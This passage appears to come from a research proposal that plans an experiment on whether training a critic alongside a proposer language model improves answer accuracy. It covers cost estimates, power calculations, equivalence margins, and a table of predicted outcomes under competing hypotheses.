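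Each tree would take 15,050 calls. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price, that is about $140 per question and $57,000 in total, compared with $200,000 for 400 trees of the original size. The analysis would be simple because the spread of the 400 measured uplifts already includes both the differences between questions and the noise within each question.

The researchers would fix a margin of 3 points before collecting the data. At half overlap, with a standard deviation of 10 points between questions, the standard error would be about 1 point. The experiment would have an 86% chance of detecting a true uplift of 3 points. If the true uplift were zero, it would have an 84% chance of showing that the uplift lies within 3 points of zero. A margin of 2 points would need about 830 questions. A pilot with 50 complete trees could check these assumptions. If the standard deviation between questions were 20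 points, the 3-point margin would need about 650 questions.

This measurement alone cannot show whether the benefit emerges during training. The researchers would also train the proposer against a frozen copy of the starting critic until its reward rose without a gain in accuracy, then repeat the measurement on the trained proposer. They would then compare two kinds of run, one that trains only the proposer against that frozen critic and one that trains both players, using the same prompts, word limits and learning rate. If final accuracy varied by 1.5 points between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points would take at least four runs of each kind, and preferably six.

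| View | Uplift with the original proposer | Uplift with the trained proposer | Training both players instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the critic adds little | Within 3 points of zero | Within 3 points of zero | Accuracy within 3 points |
| The first experiment was too noisy | Above zero | Above zero | Probably higher accuracy |
| The benefit emerges in training | Within 3 points of zero | Clearly larger | Higher accuracy |

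Training both the proposer and the critic might also raise accuracy while uplift under selection stays near zero, even with the trained proposer. In that case, the useful critiques would be ones the original critic almost never writes, so no pool of practical size would have revealed them.
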